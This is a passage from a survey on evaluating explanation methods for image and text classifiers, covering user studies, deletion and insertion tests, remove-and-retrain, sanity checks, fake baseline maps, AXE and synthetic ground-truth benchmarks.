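Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four explanation methods with 950 people in *HIVE*. Participants who saw bird classifiers' labels with explanations believed 54% to 67% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust wrong outputs. However, no group judged the labels without explanations, so participants might have trusted the AI anyway.

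Their other task gives clearer information. Participants saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same bird, one for each of four possible species, with the names hidden. They had to choose the map for the correct species and the map for the species the classifier had chosen. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| | Classifier was right | Classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Found the correct species | 71.2% | 26.4% |
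| Found the classifier's choice | 69.2% | 53.6% |

When the classifier was wrong, participants identified the species it had chosen in more than half of their answers, but they did no better than chance at identifying the correct species. The maps gave them some information about what the classifier had chosen but almost none about whether that choice was correct. Even so, participants across the studies said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate.

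Two of the four methods explain a label by pointing to similar patches in other photographs. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that participants could not follow the model's actual process because *HIVE* hid the similarity values it uses. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because early tests suggested that the full versions would overwhelm people. Poor results for these two methods may therefore be partly due to this simplification.

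### Cues that nobody suspects

A classifier makes a more serious kind of error when it gives the right label for the wrong reason, as with the wolves in snow. In the original husky study, nearly all the students mentioned the snow after seeing the maps. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would reveal a cue the user had no reason to suspect, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray.

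Researchers trained classifiers on pictures in which a small tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background always went with one label. To confirm that a classifier relied on the cue, they added it to other pictures and checked that the classifier's prediction changed to that label for more than 85% of them. They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants had been warned about possible cues. The table gives the median answers.

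| What participants saw | Sound classifier, no warning | Flawed classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Flawed classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only the concept scores led people to reject the flawed classifier, and only when people had been warned. These scores measure how much a label depends on a feature someone named in advance, so they can't reveal a tag that nobody thought to test for.

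Even without a warning, however, the explanations had some use. People who saw only labels rated both classifiers 4, whereas those who saw SmoothGrad maps or concept scores rated the flawed one 3. That lower rating could lead a careful developer to recheck the classifier, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital might still buy it.

Saliency maps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score that gives identical maps a 1. In the dog-breed task, gradient maps scored 0.71 for the classifier that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that did not. Because the two classifiers' maps looked much the same, a user who rejected the flawed classifier for highlighting the tag would have had as much reason to reject the sound one. When a classifier relied on background blur, none of the maps reliably showed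 it.

These results seem to conflict with the success of Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves. One difference is that snow fills much of a photograph and is easy to name, while a tag is small and a blur is hard to see on a map. The tasks also differed. Colin and colleagues scored people on whether they had found the classifier's rule, whereas Adebayo and colleagues asked for a recommendation and did not test Grad-CAM. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) scores explanation methods differently and argues in reply that some explanations may reveal unsuspected cues after all. Such a score can show that an explanation contains information about a cue, but not that a person would notice it.

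### From better predictions to a correct explanation

If people predict a model better after seeing explanations, that is evidence that the explanations describe the model. The evidence is strongest when the inputs are new, the model is wrong on half of them, and maps made without the model don't improve people's predictions. The husky experiment met all three conditions. If the maps had highlighted the animals' faces, people would have learned a rule that mispredicted the model on half of the photographs.

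However, an explanation can pass this test and still be incomplete. The original husky classifier responded to light backgrounds as well as snow. Someone who has learned only about the snow will predict its labels well on winter photographs, but will wrongly expect it to label a husky on white sand "husky". If the test includes no such photographs, the score won't show that the explanation is incomplete.

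The explanation could even name the wrong feature. If the model relies on snow, but snow and bare trees always appear together in the test photographs, an explanation that names the trees leads people to the same predictions as one that names the snow. Correct predictions show only that people have learned a rule that fits the tested inputs.

A good average is also weak evidence that any single explanation is correct. People could learn the snow rule from 15 maps even if three of the maps were wrong.

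Better decisions don't show that an explanation is correct either, as Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment with random highlights illustrates. Three pictures of lorikeets help people reject a wrong label, but they don't show which part of the original photograph led the classifier to choose "lorikeet".

Failure is even weaker evidence, because people may be unable to use a correct explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* tested this with line graphs of invented data. The researchers knew which stretch of each graph determined the simulated AI's decision. They highlighted regions that overlapped with that stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and showed each level of overlap to a different group of people. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the decisions for 20 more, with the highlighting still in view.

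Participants predicted less accurately when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct. But accuracy did not fall further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants predicted much better than chance. Less correct highlighting reduced the number of participants who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse. A prediction score can therefore detect a large loss of correctness, but not smaller differences between explanations.

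Some participants predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. If this holds more widely, ratings are informative mainly when researchers already know that the explanation is correct.

*HIVE* gives another case in which people often failed to predict a model's choice from an accurate explanation. One of the four methods it tested, BagNet, is a classifier that makes a map of the evidence for each label. It adds up the values in each map and chooses the label with the highest total. The maps therefore show exactly how BagNet makes its choice, and participants only had to find the one with the most evidence. On birds, they found it 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. Kim and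 colleagues suggest that the maps for the leading labels look too similar for people to tell apart.

An explanation can also be correct but not help people make the prediction they are asked for. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, a network labelled a film review positive, and Anchor's explanation was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". Participants had to predict the network's label for an altered review, in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet". Anchor's rule applies only when "bittersweet" is present, so it doesn't cover the altered review, which the network labelled negative.

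Researchers could tell these causes apart by adding a group that receives a fully correct explanation of a simple model in the same format. If those people also fail, the problem lies in the format, the task or their effort. Researchers could also check whether a successful explanation names the right feature by including test inputs, such as huskies on white sand or bare trees without snow, that separate that feature from its likely rivals.

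## Tests that alter the input or the model instead of asking people

Once researchers have photographs that separate a feature from its rivals, they can run the network on them without asking anyone to predict the result. In a perturbation test, a program makes such inputs automatically by removing or altering the features named in an explanation, then measures how much the output changes. *RISE* (2018), which introduced the masking method of that name, proposed two such tests because a measure that depends on people "cannot evaluate the correctness of an explanation".

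### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test removes pixels in the order in which a saliency map ranks them, starting with the brightest. As *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) describes it, the program replaces each pixel with a plain value, such as black or the average colour of many pictures. After each step it records the network's probability for its original label. The score is the area under this curve, which is roughly the average probability over all the steps:

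deletion = (1/(K + 1)) · Σ f(x without the k highest-ranked groups of pixels), for k = 0 to K

A low score is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test, where a high score is good, starts from a blurred copy of the picture and restores the pixels in the same order.

The table illustrates deletion with invented figures for the husky photograph. It gives the probability of "wolf" as the program removes more of the picture.

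| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow map | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Face map | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.71 |

The snow map wins, and no step involves anyone's opinion of where a wolf detector should look.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, DeYoung and colleagues use two scores that ask whether the highlighted words include all the evidence and whether they are enough on their own:

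comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

where m is the model's probability for its original label, x is the text and r is the set of highlighted words. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the evidence should lower the probability. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because the highlighted words alone should nearly preserve the probability.

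A hypothetical classifier adds 3 points for "superb", subtracts 1 for "slow" and ignores every other word. It gives the invented review "The film is slow but the ending is superb" a probability of σ(2), or 0.88, of being positive. If the explanation is "superb", deleting that word lowers the probability to σ(−1), or 0.27, so comprehensiveness is 0.61. The word alone gives σ(3), or 0.95, so sufficiency is −0.07. If the explanation is "ending", deleting that word changes nothing, so comprehensiveness is 0. The word alone gives 0.50, so sufficiency is 0.38. Both scores favour "superb", the correct explanation.

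Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree when a text repeats its evidence. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.95 if a review contains at least one strongly positive word and 0.50 if it contains none. For "A superb cast and a brilliant script", deleting either "superb" or "brilliant" leaves the output at 0.95. Each word therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0, the same as "cast", although the classifier responds to both. Only an explanation that names both words scores 0.45. An explanation that leaves out half the evidence should score lower than a complete one, but here it gets the same comprehensiveness as a wrong one. Their sufficiency scores differ, because keeping only "superb" leaves the output at 0.95, for a score of 0, while keeping only "cast" lowers it to 0.50, for a score of 0.45.

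An explanation that highlights the whole review would do very well on both scores, so researchers have to limit its length. One version of DeYoung and colleagues' test sets the limit at the average length of people's rationales for each collection, so human judgement still determines how many words are highlighted. Another version deletes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages the results. The table shows these averaged scores for one classifier of film reviews.

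| How the words were ranked | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| At random | 0.058 | 0.330 |

All three methods beat a random ranking. This comparison is needed because deleting almost any words disturbs a classifier somewhat, so a comprehensiveness of 0.05 would not have been a good score here. But on reports of medical trials, where the classifier was poor, LIME scored only 0.006 and attention did no better than chance. DeYoung and colleagues call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

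### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

Blacking out the snow in a photograph makes it unlike any photograph in the training set. If the probability of "wolf" then falls, the cause may be the missing snow or the unfamiliar black shape. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) raises this objection to deletion and insertion tests, and gives it as the reason for retraining the network.

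*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". A program removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from every picture in the dataset, and researchers train a new network on the result. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the removed pixels held important information. Retraining ensures that pictures with gaps are no longer unlike the network's training data.

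The obvious drawback is computing time. The original benchmark repeated the training five times for each method and each share of pixels removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels of pixel removal with three repetitions, for a total of 120 training runs. It used the small images in CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have required too much computation.

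A more serious problem is that the test no longer examines the network whose output needs explaining. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures a series of retrained networks, and so indicates how well a method finds the dataset's key features. In the original husky experiment, for example, if the snow were removed from every training photograph, a new network could learn to tell the animals apart by their faces. Accuracy might hardly fall, and the snow map would score badly even though it correctly explained the first network. The ROAR paper acknowledges that accuracy might not fall until all redundant features have been removed.

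*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a saliency map traced a wolf precisely, removing the highlighted pixels would leave a wolf-shaped hole that the network could learn to recognise.

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", keeps the original network and tries to make the gaps less conspicuous. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, describe how it fills each removed area with a noisy blend of its surroundings. It then compares removing the least important pixels with removing the most important ones:

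ROAD = (1/|K|) · Σ [f(x without the lowest-ranked share k) − f(x without the highest-ranked share k)]

where the sum runs over the shares in K, which in their experiments are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. A high score means that the network depended on the pixels the map ranked highest and could do without the others.

ROAD needs no retraining, though it takes more computation than masking a picture once. Like rank correlation, it depends only on how the explanation ranks the pixels, not on how much their values differ. Better filling-in can also restore the evidence that removing the pixels was meant to delete, such as snow.

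Both remedies, ROAR and ROAD, seem to favour blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's more detailed method. After the researchers smoothed their maps, the difference disappeared. Smoothing adds no information about the network, but it makes ROAR remove solid patches instead of scattered pixels, whose remaining neighbours can still carry the same information. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurriness in both tests.

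### Scrambling the network

Researchers can also alter the network instead of the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is gone, and they tested this in two ways.

The first test replaces the network's weights with random numbers. On Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, the randomization started with the layer nearest the output and worked down through 17 stages until no trained weight remained. After each stage, a new map of the same photograph was compared with the map from the trained network. Another version of the test randomized one layer at a time and left the rest intact. The test was also repeated on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

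For the second test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label "7", and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of these false labels. The network could only guess on new pictures. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation maps did not change as the weights became random, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are the product of a Guided Backpropagation map and a Grad-CAM map. Both still showed the neat outline of a bird when all the weights were random. When the labels were random, Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's output.

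Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. The other, Integrated Gradients, does something similar but averages the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Once the researchers had scrambled just the top layers, the new maps no longer matched the old ones on which pixels counted for or against the label. But the bird was still recognisable in the maps after several stages of scrambling, and the rank correlation between old and new maps stayed high if the researchers ignored the signs. Many published heat maps also ignore the signs, so a reader would have seen much the same picture before and after the scrambling.

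The bird appears in the map even when the gradients change completely, because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, where 0 is black background. Gradients of 5, −3, 2 and −1 give products of 0, 0, 2 and −1. Gradients of −4, 7, −1 and 3 give products of 0, 0, −1 and 3. Both maps are blank on the background and bright on the object.

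Adebayo and colleagues also ran the photographs through an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. The researchers warn of confirmation bias, since a person who sees the edges of a bird highlighted can easily mistake them for the reasons the network chose the label "bird".

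This is the most direct evidence against judging maps by eye. A volunteer who approved of a Guided Backpropagation map would have approved of nearly the same map from a network with random weights, so the approval could not have depended on anything the network had learned. Participants in the study by Kares and colleagues were about as satisfied with Guided Backpropagation as with Grad-CAM.

### What passing and failing the test mean

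A method that draws random noise passes. Each run gives a different pattern, so the maps before and after scrambling have nothing in common. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove a version of this for the similarity score that the test commonly uses. For matching patches of two maps A and B, one factor of that score is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

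where σ_AB is the covariance (how far the patches vary together), σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, σ_AB is 0 and the factor is close to 0, which the test counts as an excellent result. Gradient maps of many networks resemble noise, so part of their success may come from being noisy.

A method could also pass and be systematically wrong, because passing shows only that a map depends on the network in some way. If someone inverted a faithful map so that it marked the least important pixels, the inverted map would change just as much when the weights changed.

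Failure is more informative, but a bad method is not its only possible cause. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit is blank apart from the digit. A trained network uses the digit, and an untrained one also responds mainly to it. A good method might therefore give similar maps for both networks and so fail the test.

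They therefore built two tasks in which a trained and an untrained network should differ. In one, each picture held a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. In the other task, each picture paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in their examples, and its maps differed visibly from those of an untrained network. This shows that its maps can depend on what the network has learned. But the evidence is mainly example maps, which readers have to judge by eye. The results also don't make Guided Backpropagation useful for checking whether a network has learned anything from pictures of single objects.

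Binder and colleagues add that scrambling the top layers leaves part of the explanation valid. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark whether the upper layers' weights are trained or random. Some networks also have shortcuts that carry information around the scrambled layer, so their outputs barely change, and their maps should barely change either. These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but they do not explain why a map stays much the same when every layer is random.

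*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two revisions. Smooth MPRT takes repeated samples to reduce the influence of noise, and Efficient MPRT avoids the biased similarity scores. Both keep the original requirement that an explanation depend on the network's weights. Yona and Greenfeld also accept this requirement but doubt it is strict enough for choosing between methods.

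### Winning with a map of nothing

The scores themselves need testing, and a simple way is to score an explanation known to be worthless. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) introduces one called Fake-CAM, which marks every pixel as fully important except the one in the top left corner.

They evaluated it with a common test that darkens pixels more the less important they are on the map. Average Drop is the average percentage by which the network's probability then falls, with any rise counted as 0. It is close to sufficiency expressed as a percentage. Average Increase is the percentage of pictures for which the probability rises. The table shows results for ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. It includes Score-CAM, a real method that weights each channel by its effect on the label's score.

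| Map | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 33.0 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 48.5 |
| Score-CAM | 8.6 | 46.0 | 13.3 | 54.2 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.4 | 47.5 | 38.1 | 38.7 |

Fake-CAM had the best Average Drop on all six networks, because removing one corner pixel barely changes a picture. Poppi and colleagues write that it also had the best Average Increase on all six, but their own figures show Score-CAM ahead on two of them. Deletion correctly ranked Fake-CAM last every time. Insertion was less reliable, and on VGG-16 it ranked Fake-CAM above three of the five real methods, including Grad-CAM.

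Their remedy, a score called ADCC, combines Average Drop with a penalty for marking too much and a check that the map stays the same when the method explains the masked picture. Fake-CAM's ADCC was 0.01 out of 100. But Domeniconi and colleagues tested another worthless map, with every pixel set to 0.5 except one at 0 and one at 1. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks, it scored about as well as real maps on both Average Drop and ADCC. It scored low on ROAD, as it should, because nearly all its pixels tie and the order of removal is therefore arbitrary.

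Domeniconi and colleagues replaced Average Drop with ROAD in the combined score. On pictures with planted shapes, the new score agreed best with the known positions of the shapes, and Average Drop agreed worst. The new score also withstood the known fakes, which is encouraging, but ADCC withstood the first one too, so a new fake might still defeat the new score.

### Tests that disagree

Tests that measure faithfulness well should roughly agree on which methods are best. Binder and colleagues found two tests that disagreed sharply. Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients in the scrambling test, but clearly better when they covered parts of the picture with a blurred copy and compared the change in output with the map. Scrambling may be a poor test, covering may be a poor test, or the two may measure different things.

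Even deletion and insertion favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that deletion rewards a sharp map, because removing a few decisive pixels makes the probability fall quickly. Insertion rewards a more spread-out map, because it starts from an empty picture and restoring some of the surroundings helps. In the paper's experiments, RISE did best on insertion and the paper's own method did best on deletion. The researchers prefer deletion because its early steps stay close to the real picture. That is a sensible reason, but the preference also suits their method.

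Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined how much deletion scores depend on what replaces the deleted parts. They used a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, with a test set of 116 scans. They replaced patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which stops a Transformer from using a patch at all, so the patch needs no replacement. The table gives deletion scores for a random order and three of the methods. Lower scores are better.

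| Replacement | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scores about the same as a random order. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, so the first few patches probably disrupted the network's output wherever they were. With attention masking, the same Grad-CAM maps score far better than random. A researcher who had used only black patches might have concluded that none of the maps explained anything.

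Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement, but their deletion scores support a weaker claim. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the best two methods with every replacement, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error. The replacement did change how far their scores were from chance. The network was right on only 57% of the scans, although this matters less than it would in a test of diagnosis, since there are reasons for even a bad network's outputs.

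Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, report more stable results. They normally replaced pixels with black, but the trends stayed the same when they used blur, noise and other fillings. Their pictures and networks were different, so both findings can be true. Researchers would have to try several replacements on their own network to find out which finding applies.

Elisha and colleagues also object that these tests address only one question. Deletion tracks the probability of "wolf", but a user may want to know why the network chose "wolf" and not "husky", the kind of contrast that Miller considers normal in explanations. Snow might raise the probability of "wolf" against all other labels, while the choice between "wolf" and "husky" depends on the shape of the ears. Their alternative removes the marked areas and measures how far the probability of "husky" rises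 above that of "wolf". Two tests can therefore disagree because each fairly tests a different explanation.

Comparing automatic scores with people's ratings, as PASTA did, does not show which tests are good either. If people judge plausibility, the scores from a good test of faithfulness should often differ from their ratings.

### AXE: predicting the output from the named features

Rawal and colleagues give a theoretical reason to distrust tests that alter the input. A typical test makes altered copies of an input, then checks how well the explanation accounts for the model's outputs on them. For any such test, someone can design an explanation method that uses the same alterations and gets the best possible score. A method's score therefore partly reflects how closely it resembles the test. This may have helped LIME, which also makes altered copies of an input, in DeYoung and colleagues'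 deletion test.

They propose three principles for a better test:

- **Local contextualization.** The test should not always prefer the same explanation for different inputs. The reason for one loan refusal may not be the reason for another.
- **Model relativism.** The test should not always prefer the same explanation for different models. Comparing a saliency map with a person's outline of the husky breaks this rule, because the outline stays the same whether a model uses the husky or the snow.
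- **On-manifold evaluation.** The test should depend only on how the model behaves on realistic data, not on artificial inputs that it would never meet in use.

Their own test, AXE, works on tables of data, such as records of loan applicants, and needs no altered inputs. For each record it does the following:

1. Take the n features that the explanation ranks as most important, ignoring whether they counted for or against the output.
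2. Find the k other records that are most similar in those features alone.
3. Look up the model's outputs for these neighbours and let them vote.
4. Check whether the vote matches the model's output for the original record.

The AXE score is the share of records for which the neighbours' output matches the model's. In an example with two features, the model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is above 0, and the data form four clusters, one in each quarter of the graph. If an explanation names the first feature, all the neighbours have the right output and the score is about 1. If it names the second, the neighbours come equally from both sides of the boundary and the score is about 0.5. A test that nudges the named feature does worse here, because a small nudge never takes the record across the boundary, so both explanations score 0. A large nudge creates records unlike the real ones.

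Rawal and colleagues then tested AXE on models built to hide discrimination. These models used only a protected feature to make decisions about real people, favouring men for credit or white people in criminal justice. But they caused LIME or SHAP, a related method that estimates each feature's contribution, to name an irrelevant "foil" feature instead. The researchers wrote some explanations that named the protected feature and others that named a foil, then checked which ones each test rated higher.

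AXE preferred the true explanation in all ten versions of the experiment. A test that alters the features named as important failed in three, and one that alters the features named as unimportant failed in seven. The discrimination was designed to stay hidden on artificial inputs, which put tests that rely on them at a disadvantage. Still, a regulator could realistically face a model that hides discrimination this way.

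It is more doubtful that AXE measures faithfulness. The true explanations scored between 0.96 and 1.00, but the foils still scored between 0.68 and 0.77, and the models did not use them in decisions about real people. In the crime data, explanations that named some other unused feature reached 0.79. A feature can predict a model's output without influencing it if it is correlated with a feature that does. It can also do so if the model gives most people the same output, because any group of neighbours will then usually predict that output correctly.

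The experiment favoured AXE because the foils were poor substitutes for the protected feature. Lakkaraju and Bastani's example of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal would have been a harder test. The model uses only x₂, but choosing neighbours by x₁ or by x₂ selects the same records, so AXE gives an explanation that names x₁ the same score as one that names x₂.

AXE also ignores the direction of an effect. For the diabetes prediction on which the four methods disagreed, it gave SHAP a score of 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and gradients 0.4. These scores compare which features each method ranked highest, but they do not show whether a high body mass index made the model more likely to predict diabetes.

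Rawal and colleagues want explanations that help people predict a model's behaviour, and AXE is a reasonable automatic substitute for testing this with people. Like the human test, it cannot show whether a model uses snow or bare trees if the two always occur together. The on-manifold principle protects AXE from models that behave differently on artificial inputs, but it also rules out testing the model on an artificial photograph with only one of the two features, even though that could reveal which feature it uses.

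## Models whose reasons are known, and whether one correct explanation exists

Researchers who design the training data themselves can include pictures with snow but no bare trees, and pictures with bare trees but no snow. This lets them separate the two without artificial photographs. To get a model whose reasons are known, they plant a cue and confirm that the network depends on it, generate scenes whose parts a program can remove cleanly, or write the model by hand.

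We can be most certain of a model's reasons when the model is written by hand, since anyone can read it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe earlier tests that used classifiers made of written rules. Such classifiers can only test explanation methods that work from inputs and outputs alone, such as LIME. Grad-CAM needs gradients, which a set of rules doesn't have.

### A cue the network cannot do without

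Planting a cue does not guarantee that the network uses it. If every cancer X-ray carries a timestamp, a network might still diagnose from the tissue, and a map that highlighted the timestamp would then be wrong. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, 2021) find this flaw in earlier benchmarks, including Yang's (*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, 2019). They argue that a network that labels backgrounds can do so from the background alone, even if an object always appears with one kind of background.

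Their remedy was to take photographs of two similar bird species and reassign the labels at random, so that nothing about the bird could predict its label. They then altered every picture with the positive label in one of five ways, such as adding a watermark, blurring part of it or shifting its colours. A network that ignored the alteration would get about half of the 200 test pictures right, and its chance of getting 95% right would be far below one in a trillion. A network that does get 95% right must therefore be using the altered region.

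Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues measured how much of the attribution in each of these networks' maps fell inside the region where the alteration could appear. A correct map would put nearly all of it there, and a random map's share would match the fraction of the picture the region covers. The best method, SHAP, put an average of 69% inside regions that covered an average of 40% of the picture. That is better than chance, but almost a third of the attribution fell on areas with no information about the label.

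The maps were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence. For a picture without one, the correct explanation is the empty corner where the watermark would have been, which few people would choose as a reason. SHAP also attributed more to visible watermarks than to faint ones, although the networks relied on both. Users most need help with faint cues, because they can spot obvious ones themselves.

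Zhou and colleagues randomly labelled 12,000 beer reviews positive or negative, then replaced every "a", "an" and "the" with "the" in the positive reviews and "a" in the negative ones. An LSTM classifier with attention labelled over 97% of reviews correctly, so it must have used these words. They made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the attention, or 10.3% on average over 11 training runs. The LSTM probably passed information about them to neighbouring words, as in the review where very different attention weights gave the same output.

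Classifiers that first select some words and then predict from them did much better. They selected almost only articles. But when only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, these classifiers also selected articles from the other half, so a reader would have wrongly concluded that those mattered too.

### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-drawn birds to avoid the black patches and blurred areas of ordinary deletion tests. Each of the 50 invented species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. A program can redraw a scene without the beak, for example, and leave no hole. In half of the 50,000 training pictures, the program removed zero to five parts at random, so birds with missing parts were familiar to the networks.

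To find the model ground truth for a picture, the program removes one part at a time and records how far the score for the species falls. It then ranks the parts by this fall and compares that ranking with their ranking by attribution. Hesse and colleagues rescale the average rank correlation so that 0.5 means no relation. The table gives the scores for four methods on three networks, converted back to ordinary correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

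| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Pixel value times gradient | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The 0.58 for RISE was the highest of any combination of method and network tested. The ranking of the methods also changes from one network to the next, so a good result on VGG16 is a poor guide to results on ResNet-50. Many methods did better at identifying which parts mattered at all. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the methods fail to convey how much each part matters, or that a map is too simple a description of the network.

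BagNet's maps show exactly how it arrives at a label, yet their correlation with the removal test was only 0.52, probably because the two measure different things. The map shows how much the patches on the beak added to the label's total. Removing the beak measures the difference between those patches' contribution and that of whatever replaces them, which can also raise or lower the total.

Removing parts one at a time can also miss parts that the network uses, just as deleting only "superb" or only "brilliant" from a review that contains both can leave the output unchanged. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their ground truth is an approximation that treats the network as if it handled each part separately.

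Researchers still use the benchmark. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) tested a method that builds maps from named features such as "yellow beak". On ResNet-50 its correlation was 0.28, compared with 0.08 to 0.22 for five other methods. They gave it the benchmark's own list of bird parts as features, which probably helped.

### Questions about coloured shapes

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) tested ten explanation methods on a network that answers questions about computer-drawn scenes. Each of the 10,000 pictures shows three to ten shapes on a plain grey surface. The dataset has 39,761 simple questions about a single object, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and 100,000 complex questions that involve counting, comparing or locating objects.

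They scored each map in two ways. The first is the share of all attribution that falls on the relevant object:

mass accuracy = attribution on the object / attribution over the whole picture

The second score is the fraction of the map's K brightest pixels that fall on the object, where K is the number of pixels the object covers. The first score, unlike intersection over union, doesn't penalise a map for marking only part of the object. Arras and colleagues reported the best-scoring settings for each method, so the comparison shows what a method can achieve when someone already knows which pixels the map should mark, which users of an ordinary network do not.

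CLEVR-XAI works without altering the pictures or the network, but its ground truth comes from the question, not from the network. The empty background carries no information, so a network that answers well must use the objects, but it may also use objects other than the sphere. It might judge the sphere to be tiny by comparing it with its neighbours, and a map that correctly marked those neighbours would lose points.

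For complex questions, Arras and colleagues used three sets of relevant objects because they could not settle on one. One question requires finding a small brown sphere among the shiny objects and then finding the other objects of its size. The narrowest set includes only the sphere. The next adds three other small objects, and the broadest also adds a large purple cylinder, because it is shiny. All three sets are reasonable, and the same map would score differently against each.

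### Silhouettes, outlines and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method of removing parts to other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, and converted each silhouette into a series of numbers by measuring the distance from the bird's centre to each point on its outline. They also built a table of about four million invented records with three features, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

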